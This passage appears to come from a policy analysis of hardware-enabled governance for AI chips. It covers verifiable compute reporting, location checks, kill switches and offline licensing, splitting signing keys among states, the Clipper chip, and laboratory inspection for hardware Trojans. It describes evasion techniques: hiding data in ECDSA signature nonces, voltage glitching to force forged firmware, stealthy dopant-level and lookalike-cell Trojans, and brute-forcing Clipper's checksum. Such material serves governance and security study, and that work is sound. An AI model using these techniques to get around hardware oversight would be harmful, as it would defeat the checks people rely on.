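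Petrie and colleagues give the example of proving that a developer trained a model with fewer than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶, which an American executive order once used as a reporting threshold. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and sends the encrypted count to the others in the cluster. If 10,000 chips each performed 5 × 10²¹ operations, the total is 5 × 10²⁵. The processors sign a statement that the total is below the limit, and only that statement leaves the building. The verifier doesn't learn the exact total, or anything about the model's design or training data.

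The verifier also needs a reason to believe the count. One method uses hashes, which are short numbers computed from files. A hash changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. The device stores hashes of the data entering and leaving the chip at each stage of the work. Later, the verifier picks some stages at random, and a trusted machine on the owner's premises repeats them and compares the results. If the owner had misdescribed 5% of the stages, a check of 100 stages would have about a 0.6% chance of missing every false one. At 1%, that chance rises to about 37%, so detecting small violations requires much larger samples.

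*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to gather raw evidence of computer use from outside the chip. It relies on other methods to decide whether the declared work complies with the rules and to prevent the owner from using undeclared chips elsewhere. FlexHEG doesn't solve the problem of undeclared chips either, because a guarantee processor can't observe a chip that doesn't have one.

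The secure enclosure stops the owner from tampering with the evidence. For checks on past use, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough if tampering with many devices would leave traces. For binding promises about future use, they want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently when someone breaks in, because the owner could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip. A buyer that agrees only to report past use could therefore refuse the disabling mechanism, but would have to let someone examine the enclosures.

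Restricting the chip to short answers in a fixed format would reduce what it could leak, but the signatures on those answers could still carry hidden data. ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, includes a new random number in every signature. A malicious chip could use that number to hide up to about 32 bytes, which anyone with a copy of the chip's private key could read. One reply could leak an encryption key. Hourly replies could leak about 280 kilobytes a year, far too little for the weights of a large model. The designer can prevent this by using a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, and a suspicious buyer should insist on such a scheme.

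### How far FlexHEG is from deployment

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the sophistication of the rules. Petrie and Aarne aim for large-scale deployment by 2027. Their rough guess is that an extra cost of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical cases, 5% if regulation requires the device, and 20% if the device has high-level support. These figures are limits on what owners might accept, not predictions of what the device would cost.

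Building the guarantee processor into new chips would give the best security but take the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI work. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Separate devices that attach to existing chips could be ready sooner, but an owner could detach them more easily.

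New firmware would be faster still but harder for a buyer to verify, because auditors may struggle to confirm what firmware is doing on a proprietary chip. It also relies on the chip's existing defences. An attacker with physical access can sometimes make the chip accept a forgery by disturbing the voltage while it checks a firmware signature.

Some checks on use also conflict with existing privacy protections. A separate device could inspect a workload by reading the AI chip's memory, but Nvidia's current confidential computing feature blocks such access to protect customers' data during processing. Petrie and Aarne say that Nvidia may have to modify the feature. A buyer might reasonably see this change as weakening a protection it already has in exchange for an unfinished one.

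The most ambitious checks may not be possible without exposing more of the owner's work. States might want proof that a model lacks some dangerous ability, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues think a FlexHEG could plausibly verify that no such training took place, but they think doing so while preserving privacy would be very difficult. O'Gara and colleagues also list privacy as an open problem, along with resistance to tampering by states.

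### Whether a narrow channel stays narrow

Supporters of location checks argue that the checks protect the owner's privacy. IAPS writes that its methods "would not allow any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring", because they let owners make verifiable claims about where their chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says a ping is not a backdoor, since a backdoor gives hidden and undocumented access. Both claims fairly describe the basic protocol.

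But some of the same proposals give buyers reason to fear that location checks could become a means of control. IAPS suggests that regulators could later disable or slow chips whose location they couldn't verify. The implementation outline would allow this after thorough testing, and O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating chips found in countries under export controls.

Critics also object to the network connection itself. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that CSET's preferred design would open a network path into the protected area that holds the chip's attestation keys. It adds that hackers could attack the landmark servers, of which such a system might need 39 to 500. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that these weaknesses would extend to allied countries that rely on American technology. The risk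 depends on the implementation, since a chip that only signs a random number exposes much less than one that accepts general commands.

The issuing state could expand the checks without changing the chip, by pinging it more often or from more places. The owner would notice the extra messages and could refuse to answer. Making the chip report how heavily it was being used, or slow down after a failed check, would normally require new firmware. But the vendor can already sign new firmware for chips that have no location feature, so it's unclear how much difference the feature makes.

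Having to keep a connection open, and perhaps install the vendor's updates to remain compliant, probably makes little technical difference to a commercial cloud company that is already online and routinely installs updates. It matters more to an owner that would otherwise isolate its data centre. Once the landmarks, the registry and the duty to answer were in place, a later government could also expand the system much more easily than it could build one. The argument is therefore strongest for sensitive sites, which have the most reason to choose on-site audits instead.

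FlexHEG is more exposed to this objection than a simple ping, because its guarantee processor already has access to everything that enters or leaves the chip. Expanding what it discloses would require changing the rules on what it may release, which its designers deliberately made easy to update, so the buyer's protection depends largely on who has to approve an update.

### What a design on paper can prove

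Designers can prove that certain conclusions follow from certain assumptions. For example, the distance limit holds if the landmark is honest and only the chip has its key. A rival's engineers can check this reasoning without trusting the designers.

However, this proof mainly reassures the issuing state. The buyer wants to know that the chip sends nothing else and has no hidden switch, and a published protocol can't show either. Petrie and Aarne require that FlexHEG contain no backdoors for surveillance or control and that third parties can verify its operation. These requirements are sensible, but stating them doesn't establish that a manufactured device meets them.

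A buyer can enforce some limits itself by putting its own gateway between the chips and the outside world and allowing through only messages of an agreed size, format and frequency. This restricts leaks over the network even if the chip is malicious, but it can't stop a hidden timer from disabling the chip.

Buyers can also learn from a design which powers a stated purpose doesn't require. Finding a smuggled chip takes a signature and a clock, neither of which can disable it. If the issuing state also insists on an off-switch, the buyer knows that the state wants to control the chip as well as locate it.

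## Designs that divide control of the keys

A firmware update can add a kill switch after a chip is sold, so a promise that the chip has none is worth little unless the buyer can trust whoever signs the updates. Today, that is normally the vendor alone. Several designs would divide the power to sign, so that no government, and no company under its orders, could approve an update without the agreement of others.

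### Why the firmware key matters most

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) roughly estimates that developing firmware to make existing chips depend on licences from a regulator would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the security features this firmware would need.

The owner could not undo such an update. Many chips have rollback protection, which records the lowest firmware version the chip will accept and never lets that number fall. This normally stops attackers from reinstalling old firmware with known vulnerabilities. But if a licensing update raised the number, the chip would also reject the older firmware that had no licence check. The owner could decline to install the update, although Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install it,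 or that installing it could become a condition of the warranty.

Dividing only the licence key would not solve this. In Petrie's design, the chip checks each licence against the regulator's public key, which sits in the firmware that the manufacturer signs. Whoever signs the firmware can therefore replace the regulator's key or remove the check. In a design like this, the holder of the firmware key better fits the term "governing authority", which *Resourced Authority* (2026) uses for whoever holds the licence-signing key.

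The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* builds the public keys into the circuit, so no update can change them. But this fixes the list of signatories for the life of the chip. If a government lost its key or left the agreement, the others could replace its key only in chips not yet made.

### What happens when a licence lapses

Petrie's design measures each offline licence in clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is about a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second. An owner whose data centre is offline can request licences by email and carry them into the data centre.

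Petrie worries that owners could stockpile licences, and suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old ones before issuing more. But a stockpile would also protect lawful buyers against a cut-off. A government with a year's licences in reserve would have a year to respond.

The embedded design prevents stockpiling of licences, because each security block on the chip generates a random number and a licence works only for that number. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a blackout a data centre could not restart until the issuer had answered its requests for new licences.

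The designer also has to decide what an unlicensed chip does. It could halt, as in Petrie's design, or fall back to 1% of its performance, as in the RAND version that Ansari cites. It could also keep running and only report the lapse. A chip that keeps running is still useful to a smuggler, but if the chip halts, every failure by the issuer causes an outage for the buyer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that, in the worst case, an attacker who destroyed every copy of the licensing keys would disable the chips permanently. The paper recommends backups in several countries or regions, but each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

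Aarne and Petrie describe a compromise in which a chip reverts to a "baseline ruleset" when its permission expires. Small clusters could still run anything, and certain approved workloads would stay available permanently. A hospital, for example, could keep using its diagnostic model while a large training run stopped. This would address much of what an ally fears and leave the issuing state most of its power over frontier AI. However, Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build into early devices. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should allow, because a more generous baseline protects the owner better but leaves the issuing state less to enforce.

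Most detailed proposals for AI treaties include some power to stop chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that six include such a power: three have only kill switches, two have only firmware-based offline licensing, and one has both. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not objections about sovereignty. Some proposals concentrate this power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a central authority renew licences, and CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, would leave renewal to the manufacturer or a regulator.

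### Splitting a key among five states

The oldest way to divide a key is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any two officials recover a secret number together, a dealer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, then gives each official a different point on the line. Any two officials can use their points to draw the line and find the number, but one official alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require four officials, the dealer uses a cubic curve, which takes four points to fix.

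To sign with a key split this way, the officials must combine their shares to rebuild it, and whoever rebuilds it can keep a copy. With a threshold signature, the whole key never has to exist in one place. Each holder uses its own share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into one that the chip can check.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a simpler method with the same effect. Each state creates its own private key, and the chip stores all the public keys. When an update arrives, the chip checks its signatures, ignoring those from unknown keys and repeat signatures from the same key, and installs the update once it has counted k valid ones. This method needs no dealer, and anyone can see which states approved the update.

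Suppose the United States, Japan, India, Switzerland and Brazil each hold one signing key, and the chips are in Brazil. If an order to disable the chips needs four of the five signatures, any two states can block it by refusing to sign. Brazil can therefore prevent the shutdown if one other state also refuses.

If the chips instead run on licences, and each renewal needs four of the five signatures, any two states can stop the chips by refusing to sign. The four-signature threshold protects Brazil when stopping the chips takes an order, but here the United States would need only one partner to stop them, and Brazil could not prevent it.

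If an action needs k of n signatures, any n − k + 1 holders can block it. Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, which is one too few. If an action needs four of five signatures, for example, one refusal still leaves enough to proceed. The table applies the n − k + 1 rule to five states.

| Signatures required, out of five | States needed to disable chips by order | States needed to stop chips by refusing a renewal |
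|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A buyer should therefore want a shutdown order to require many signatures and a licence renewal to require few. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them withheld one. An issuing state that cares about enforcement wants the opposite, because under a one-signature rule a smuggler needs only one friendly government. No threshold can resolve this conflict, because the chip counts signatures and can't detect the reasons for them. If four states can stop a smuggler's chips in Brazil over Brazil's objection, they can also stop a Brazilian ministry's chips during a trade dispute.

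The number of independent keyholders matters more than the number of keys. If Japan, India and Switzerland all depended heavily on American protection or trade, a four-of-five rule would protect Brazil little better than a promise from Washington.

If five governments each hold a key, four must act together to disable chips deliberately, whether the design uses a disabling order that needs four signatures or a license renewal that needs two, because blocking a renewal takes four governments refusing to sign. If all five stopped responding by accident, chips that shut down only on an order would keep running, while chips that need a renewed license would stop.

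Requiring many signatures for each renewal makes accidental shutdowns likely. Suppose each of five governments independently has a 5% chance of missing a monthly deadline, perhaps because of a cyberattack or a change of minister. If renewal needs four signatures, it would fail about 2.3% of the time, making at least one shutdown over three years more likely than not. With a threshold of two signatures, the chance of a shutdown over three years would be about 0.1%. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems of multiparty control and reports that nobody has built a prototype.

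### Who should hold the keys

If the seller alone holds the keys, it can issue urgent patches at once without anyone else's agreement, which is one reason this arrangement is normal. However, abuse then requires no collusion with anyone outside the company. The issuing state has to coerce only one company, which is subject to its laws. Petrie adds that a thief could take the firmware key, or an employee could be persuaded to plant a backdoor.

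Under joint signing, the chip accepts firmware only if both the vendor and the buyer government have signed it. The issuing state can no longer add a kill switch just by ordering the vendor to, though it could still pressure the buyer, for instance by withholding the next shipment until the buyer signs. If the two sides stop cooperating, the chips keep running their existing firmware, which becomes less secure as researchers find new vulnerabilities. Private owners are the most exposed to collusion, because their own government and the vendor could agree to install monitoring.

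Joint signing is also hard to manage across many countries. A vendor with customers in 50 countries might need 50 governments to approve one urgent patch, and a chip that a Brazilian company resold to an Indian one would still need Brazil's signature.

A multilateral body makes coercion harder, because the issuing state has to persuade several governments. It also makes deadlock more likely, since members may withhold signatures over unrelated disputes, which would also slow patches. A buyer that holds no key may face collusion among several governments instead of a threat from one.

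A neutral escrow agent could protect the buyer by countersigning every update, much as in joint signing. It could instead hold a spare licensing key and release it to the buyer if the issuer stopped renewing licences without good cause. The spare key would protect against a cut-off but not against a malicious update.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes an ordinary escrow agent as a disinterested party legally bound to follow known rules. For chips, the agent would have to judge whether a refusal was justified, perhaps while both governments disputed the facts, and the buyer's licences might expire before it decided. A countersigning agent could also hold up an urgent patch. A single agent in Geneva could collude with one side or give in to a threat against Switzerland's chip supply. Dividing the spare key among agents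 in different countries would reduce these risks but bring back the problem of deadlock.

Copying keys at the factory could undermine all of these arrangements. If the seller creates a signing key and then hands out the shares, it may have kept the original. Countersigning would then be worthless, although a spare key in escrow would still work, because the buyer needs only a working copy out of the issuer's reach. Governments can avoid this problem by generating their own keys. But the factory could also put an extra public key on the chip, which would secretly let it override all the other keyholders. Whether the buyer could find that key depends on what laboratory inspection can detect. The factory could also copy the chip's own private key, which would let someone impersonate the chip regardless of who controlled its updates.

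### The patching dilemma

The remaining option is firmware that nobody can change. It has no update key to steal and no key-holder to coerce, and governments cannot deadlock or collude over updates after the sale. A factory could still hide a second way to load code, or copy the chip's own key.

The drawback of refusing all updates is that mistakes in the firmware can never be fixed. Firmware for a complicated chip will almost certainly have security holes, and an intelligence agency that found one could perhaps use it to read data or halt the chip. The issuing state might well find it first, since it can ask the designer for help. A buyer that refuses updates to keep out a kill switch may therefore be keeping a flaw that could be used to the same effect.

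Allowing updates brings back the risk of a malicious one. Co-signers can inspect each update first, but if this takes three weeks, the chips remain exposed during that time to any flaw the update would fix. If co-signers sign emergency patches unread, an attacker could get a malicious update signed by calling it an emergency.

Inspection by rival governments also creates a security risk. A patch usually reveals the vulnerability it fixes, so sending it to five governments for review could give their intelligence agencies a way to attack every unpatched chip. The vendor might reasonably prefer to tell nobody until the patch was ready to install, which would defeat the purpose of review.

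*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that different changes could need different majorities, with a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. This would help with routine changes, but fixing a serious security hole may take more than a new setting. The vendor could also publish the source code in a form that lets each co-signer build the update and confirm that it matches the vendor's. This would speed up inspection but would not solve Thompson's problem of the compromised compiler.

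Aarne and Petrie discuss a "ratchet", under which new rules can only be more permissive than old ones. The simplest version lets owners choose whether to install each update, so they can reject any that would add restrictions. But then nobody can force an owner to fix a flaw that lets the chip evade the original rules. A permanent baseline has a similar weakness, because a flaw in the baseline version can be fixed only if the owner cooperates.

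Licensing can also take away a buyer's choice over whether to update firmware. In one FlexHEG option, each licence specifies the lowest firmware version that may run, so a buyer would have to install the latest update or let its chips stop. Whoever renewed the licences could then force a malicious update on the buyer if they could also get it signed. A buyer that negotiates a veto over firmware should therefore make sure its licences set no minimum version.

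### What the FlexHEG authors propose

Aarne and Petrie start from a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, whose public keys go into each device during assembly. All of them must sign every change to the firmware or the rules, so any one of them can veto a change.

Unanimity protects each approver from hostile changes. But FlexHEG firmware would expire unless owners kept updating it, so a single approver could shut down every device by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie describe an especially bad case, in which a state secretly breaks the restrictions on its own chips and then blocks updates for everyone else's. They would therefore let a smaller fraction of approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the existing version.

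This reduces the problem but does not remove it. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could block an extension to force concessions from the third. If one signature were enough, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old version for its own data centres. One remedy would be to keep each approver's private key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

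They also consider ordinary voting, where a change needs k of n votes, but object that a majority could single out one state, for example by slowing a type of chip that only that state used. They therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto. Smaller states might share one approver's seat as a bloc, which would give Brazil some influence but not control. A buyer should also check who can change the list of signatories, because an update could remove a state's key and, with it, the state's veto.

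Some governments might want the power to stop one another's chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing, which would give states that were behind in AI some leverage over the leaders. A rival might find this arrangement more believable than a promise that no switch exists, because the rival could disable chips in return. The veto would not help a state without a key, and every member's computing would depend on relations among all the members.

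On balance, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips. If so, governments might do better to reduce what the keys can do than to refine the rules for sharing them.

### The Clipper chip

In the 1990s, the United States tried dividing control of the keys to encrypted telephone calls. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts that AT&T announced a voice-encryption device in 1992, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. Clipper offered strong encryption in products that companies could freely export, but the government could decrypt the calls.

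Each chip had its own secret "unit key". The government would split this key into two parts, each useless without the other, and give one to an agency in the Commerce Department and the other to an agency in the Treasury. At the start of every call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number and the key for that call, which it had encrypted with the unit key. Police with a court order could take the serial number to both agencies, combine the two parts and decrypt the call.

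The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless this block looked valid. But it didn't have the sender's unit key, so it could only test a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the call's details. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, experimented with a related device lent by the NSA and found that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts. The call was then fully encrypted, and the police could not use the block.

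Few customers bought Clipper. Only AT&T produced a full product with the chip, and the government had promised to buy a significant number as an incentive. According to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone security devices by early 1996, including models without Clipper. Most buyers of the Clipper-only model were in the US government. Crypto Museum describes the chip as defunct by 1996.

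Clipper is a warning against dividing keys in name only. Its two key-holders were both part of the US executive branch, so a foreign user had no more protection than one key-holder would have given. Someone also knew each unit key when the factory programmed the chip, and nobody could change the key afterwards, so splitting it could not fix this weakness. The encryption method was secret, so users had to rely on a few experts with security clearances who had reviewed it.

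NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites Clipper as proof that kill switches and backdoors are dangerous. The loss of trust it describes was real, but Blaze's flaw is weaker evidence for the claim. The flaw let users evade government access but did not let outsiders listen to their calls. It shows that a control can fail at an unexpected point, which should worry the issuing state at least as much as the buyer. A modern chip that checked a proper digital signature would not have this flaw, because nobody could forge the signature in 65,536 tries.

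The comparison with Clipper also depends on the feature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location verification is fundamentally different from Clipper because it has no decryption backdoor. This is correct for a simple ping, but offline licensing is closer to Clipper because an outsider holds a key that gives power over the owner's device. However, the owner would notice a lapsed licence, whereas a Clipper user could not tell that someone had decrypted a call.

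Clipper's commercial failure is weak evidence of what buyers of AI chips will do. Clipper was voluntary, so buyers could choose other encryption or none. Its price, its secrecy and distrust of the government may all have put them off, and we cannot tell from one failed product which mattered most. A government that wants advanced AI chips has few suppliers to choose from, so it may accept terms that telephone buyers in the 1990s could easily refuse.

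## Laboratory evidence: whether inspection can rule out a hidden switch

Dividing the keys protects a buyer only if the chip has no extra key and no other way in, and someone has to check that on the hardware itself. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, mostly on chips older and far smaller than those that run AI.

A hidden switch could enter a chip at five stages, and each needs a different check.

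| Stage | What someone could add | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A circuit that halts the chip on a secret signal | Reading the design's source code |
| Design tools | The same circuit, added by the software that turns the code into a layout | Running the tools again and comparing the results |
| Factory | Extra or changed circuits | Comparing electron-microscope images with the layout |
| Packaging | An extra or substituted component | X-ray or infrared imaging |
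| Firmware | An instruction to halt or slow down | Reading the source code and rebuilding the firmware from it |

Testers can also run the finished chip to check that it behaves correctly. This functional testing could expose a switch added at any stage, but only if testers happen to trigger it. Some researchers therefore look for side effects of the hidden circuit, called a hardware Trojan. In *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, sensors built into 28-nanometre chips distinguished every altered device from every clean one, though for only one kind of alteration. A buyer using this method would also rely on sensors that the seller designed.

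### Comparing a chip with its design

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested whether an electron microscope can reveal changes made at the factory. They used four chips that Moos had designed for his doctoral research, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations. (These numbers now mainly label generations of manufacturing process, and smaller means newer.)

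The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one team altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. This produces the same kind of mismatch between chip and file. For each chip, the team changed ten standard cells at random positions. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit that performs a logical operation. Four of the changes imitated an added cell, and six imitated a replaced cell.

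A second team didn't know what the changes were or where to find them. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer, which contains the cells, and used software to compare each cell with the design.

| Process | Cells | Area | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
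| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the newest chip, a 28-nanometre design, where the team found only three of the six replaced cells. With so few cells tested, the true detection rate for replaced cells on that chip could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Some of the difficulty was practical, since a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells on that chip. The researchers expected a clean room and a better microscope to help.

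### Alterations that look normal

A real attacker would not choose cells at random. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) proposed keeping the circuit's shape and changing only its doping, the traces of other elements that determine how silicon conducts. The paper applied this to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The altered generator could produce numbers with far less than the intended 128 bits of randomness and still pass its built-in self-test and a standard set of US government tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*. Encryption keys made from those numbers would look normal to the owner but be much easier for the attacker to guess.

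Becker and colleagues had assumed that microscopes could not see changes in a chip's doping. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, examined a chip that used the same principle and found that an electron microscope could distinguish all the doping patterns. Photographing the doping might take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a layer of metal wiring, so an inspector trying to save time could still miss the change.

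Some alterations are harder to see. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues searched the 2023 images for cells that look alike but do different jobs, and found such pairs in all four chips. At 28 nanometres, five pairs were indistinguishable by their measure, compared with at most one in each older process. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. They then designed, but did not manufacture, altered versions of a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version was enough to give every program the highest level of access.

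Their other results are more encouraging. Improved software found all 24 replaced cells from the original test, including three the first team had missed, although it also raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. A designer can also avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, which made the 28-nanometre processor only 0.013% larger. Only the designer can do this, so the buyer would need the seller's help. A kill switch that waits for a secret signal would also need many more changed cells than the two in the experiment, giving inspectors more chances to notice one.

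### From test chips to AI chips

The 28-nanometre process dates from around 2011. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 with a process from the 5-nanometre generation, and the chip has about 80 billion transistors on 814 mm² of silicon. At the speed of the 2023 study, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph one layer of the H100. If the smaller features required pixels half as wide, it would need 14 years.

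Using fifty microscopes could cut the scan to just over three months. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies of a chip to different layers so that laboratories can scan them all at once. The wiring above the cells also needs checking, because someone could change a connection without changing any cell.

False alarms would be another problem. If an H100 has 5 billion cells, the 2023 study's rate at 28 nanometres would produce about 1.2 million of them. Dorschel and colleagues' software had a lower rate for replaced cells at 28 nanometres, but would still produce about 300,000. They also expect lookalike cells to become more common in newer processes, though they had only one 28-nanometre chip to judge from.

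One experiment used a process closer to those of current AI chips, but it tested only layouts, not manufactured chips. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes this contest, in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

A buyer could save time by inspecting only the root of trust and the memory that holds the first firmware to run. If these cover a square millimetre or two, the area would be similar to that inspected in the 2023 study. But this could miss a kill switch elsewhere, such as in the circuits that supply power or timing signals to the rest of the chip.

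### How many chips to open

Electron-microscope inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If someone has altered 1% of a large shipment and the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens, opening 300 randomly chosen chips would catch at least one altered chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, the sample would cost $9 million before laboratory fees.

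If only 0.1% of the chips were altered, opening 300 would catch an altered one 26% of the time, and the buyer would have to open about 3,000 to get back to 95%. Laboratory errors also reduce the chance of detection. If 1% of chips were altered and the laboratory recognised only half of the altered chips it opened, a sample of 300 would catch one 78% of the time. That assumes misses are random, caused by stray dust, for example. If the alteration uses lookalike cells, the laboratory may miss it in every chip, in which case opening more chips won't help.

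Sampling protects better against mass disabling than against targeted spying. An attacker would need to alter far more than 1% of a country's chips to cripple its computing. If half of them had a switch, a random sample of five would include at least one of those chips 97% of the time. For spying, one altered chip in the right ministry might be enough.

A factory would also find it awkward to alter only a few chips, because it prints all chips of one design from the same masks, or stencils. Swapping chips during packaging or shipping would be an easier way to target one customer. The buyer should therefore choose which chips to inspect after delivery, since a seller that made the choice could send chips without the switch.

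### Checking chips without destroying them

A buyer could check every chip it planned to use if the inspection method were non-destructive. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional X-ray images of a commercial chip with a resolution of 4 nanometres. However, the researchers had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide, and an H100 has the area of more than 30 million such samples. The institute has also imaged a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres without isolating a small piece. Both methods need X-rays from a particle accelerator the size of a building, so the buyer would have to send its chips away and trust everyone who handled them.

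Infrared inspection is much cheaper. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a chip's circuits can be photographed through its back. Huang (2023) did this with modified digital cameras in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*. The chip can stay on its circuit board if the back of the silicon is exposed. Each pixel covered between 1 and 2 micrometres, which was fine enough to identify memory blocks and other large structures. But a logic gate is only about 0.8 micrometres tall even in a 28-nanometre process, so the images could reveal a substituted chip or a large added circuit but not a swapped gate.

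Huang proposes combining these images with a self-test that the chip could fake only with extra circuitry large enough to see. The chip's designer would have to include the self-test, and chips made with newer processes would need a more elaborate one because the same circuitry takes up less space on them.

Governed chips are harder to inspect because they have to resist tampering by their owners. The FlexHEG's tamper response is a bigger obstacle to checking chips the buyer intends to use than to checking a sample the laboratory will destroy anyway. Even in a sample, though, it could erase a stored key or program that the inspectors want to read.

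### A switch in the original design

The imaging studies compare chips with a design that is assumed to be trustworthy. But a buyer that distrusts the United States has more reason to worry about the design than about manufacturing, because Washington has legal power over Nvidia, which designs the chips, and less control over TSMC, which makes them. If the design contained a switch, every chip would match its design file, and the comparison would not reveal the switch. Inspectors could open a chip and image the switch, but they would have to recognise it among billions of legitimate circuits.

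To check for a hidden switch, inspectors would want the design's source code, which describes in readable form what each circuit should do. They would also need to check that the layout matches the code and that the chip matches the layout. Baker and colleagues note that companies already reconstruct circuits from images of chips, for example in patent disputes. A buyer could therefore do some of this work without the seller's permission, but the work would be much slower without the source code.

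The seller may refuse to share the code because the code is one of its most valuable secrets, and the issuing state may forbid disclosure to a rival. Baker and colleagues argue that disclosure might do less damage than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, but this argument is unlikely to persuade Nvidia. The seller could instead let inspectors read the code under supervision, as Huawei did for Britain.

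Cryptography might eventually let a buyer check a chip's design without seeing it. *BlindMarket* (2026) describes software that tests whether a secret design has a stated property, and reports trials on small circuits, some with known hidden functions. However, the prototype assumes that both sides follow the protocol, which a rival could not assume. The buyer also has to specify what to test. Specifying that no wrong password should unlock a particular circuit is fairly easy, but defining every form that a kill switch could take is much harder.

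### Rebuilding firmware and layouts

For firmware, a buyer can use a reproducible build to check that the source code it has read produces the file the vendor signed. The vendor shares the code, the exact versions of its tools and their settings. The buyer compiles the code on its own computers and compares the two files, leaving out the signature. If the vendor has removed sources of variation, such as the build date, the files should match bit for bit. A mismatch means the code, tools or settings differed. A match is strong evidence that the vendor added nothing to this file after sharing the code, though both sides could still have used a compiler that inserts a backdoor, like Thompson's.

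Chip layouts are harder to reproduce. Baker and colleagues note that design software may not give the same result twice, and that a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) argues that if anyone could reproduce a chip design with open tools, outsiders could verify every step. But commercial tools still perform better, and factories don't publish the data needed to design for their most advanced processes.

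Buyers also need to know that the chip is running the firmware they checked. Attestation should show this, but the code that measures the firmware is itself firmware, so a malicious version could misreport its contents. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some chips and physically reading the memory that holds the first code to run.

### What open roots of trust leave unproved

OpenTitan and Caliptra are roots of trust with public designs. OpenTitan is used in Chromebooks and Caliptra in data-centre chips, according to *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026). A buyer can review these designs without asking the seller, and can hire anyone to help.

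But a public design does not prove that the factory built it, so the buyer still needs to inspect samples. It also does not prove that the root of trust controls the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that the root of trust could be a decoy, while a hidden component controls the chip. Even a genuine root of trust accepts firmware signed with whichever keys the manufacturer installed. And if the design of the rest of the chip is secret, a switch there could stop the chip without involving the root of trust.

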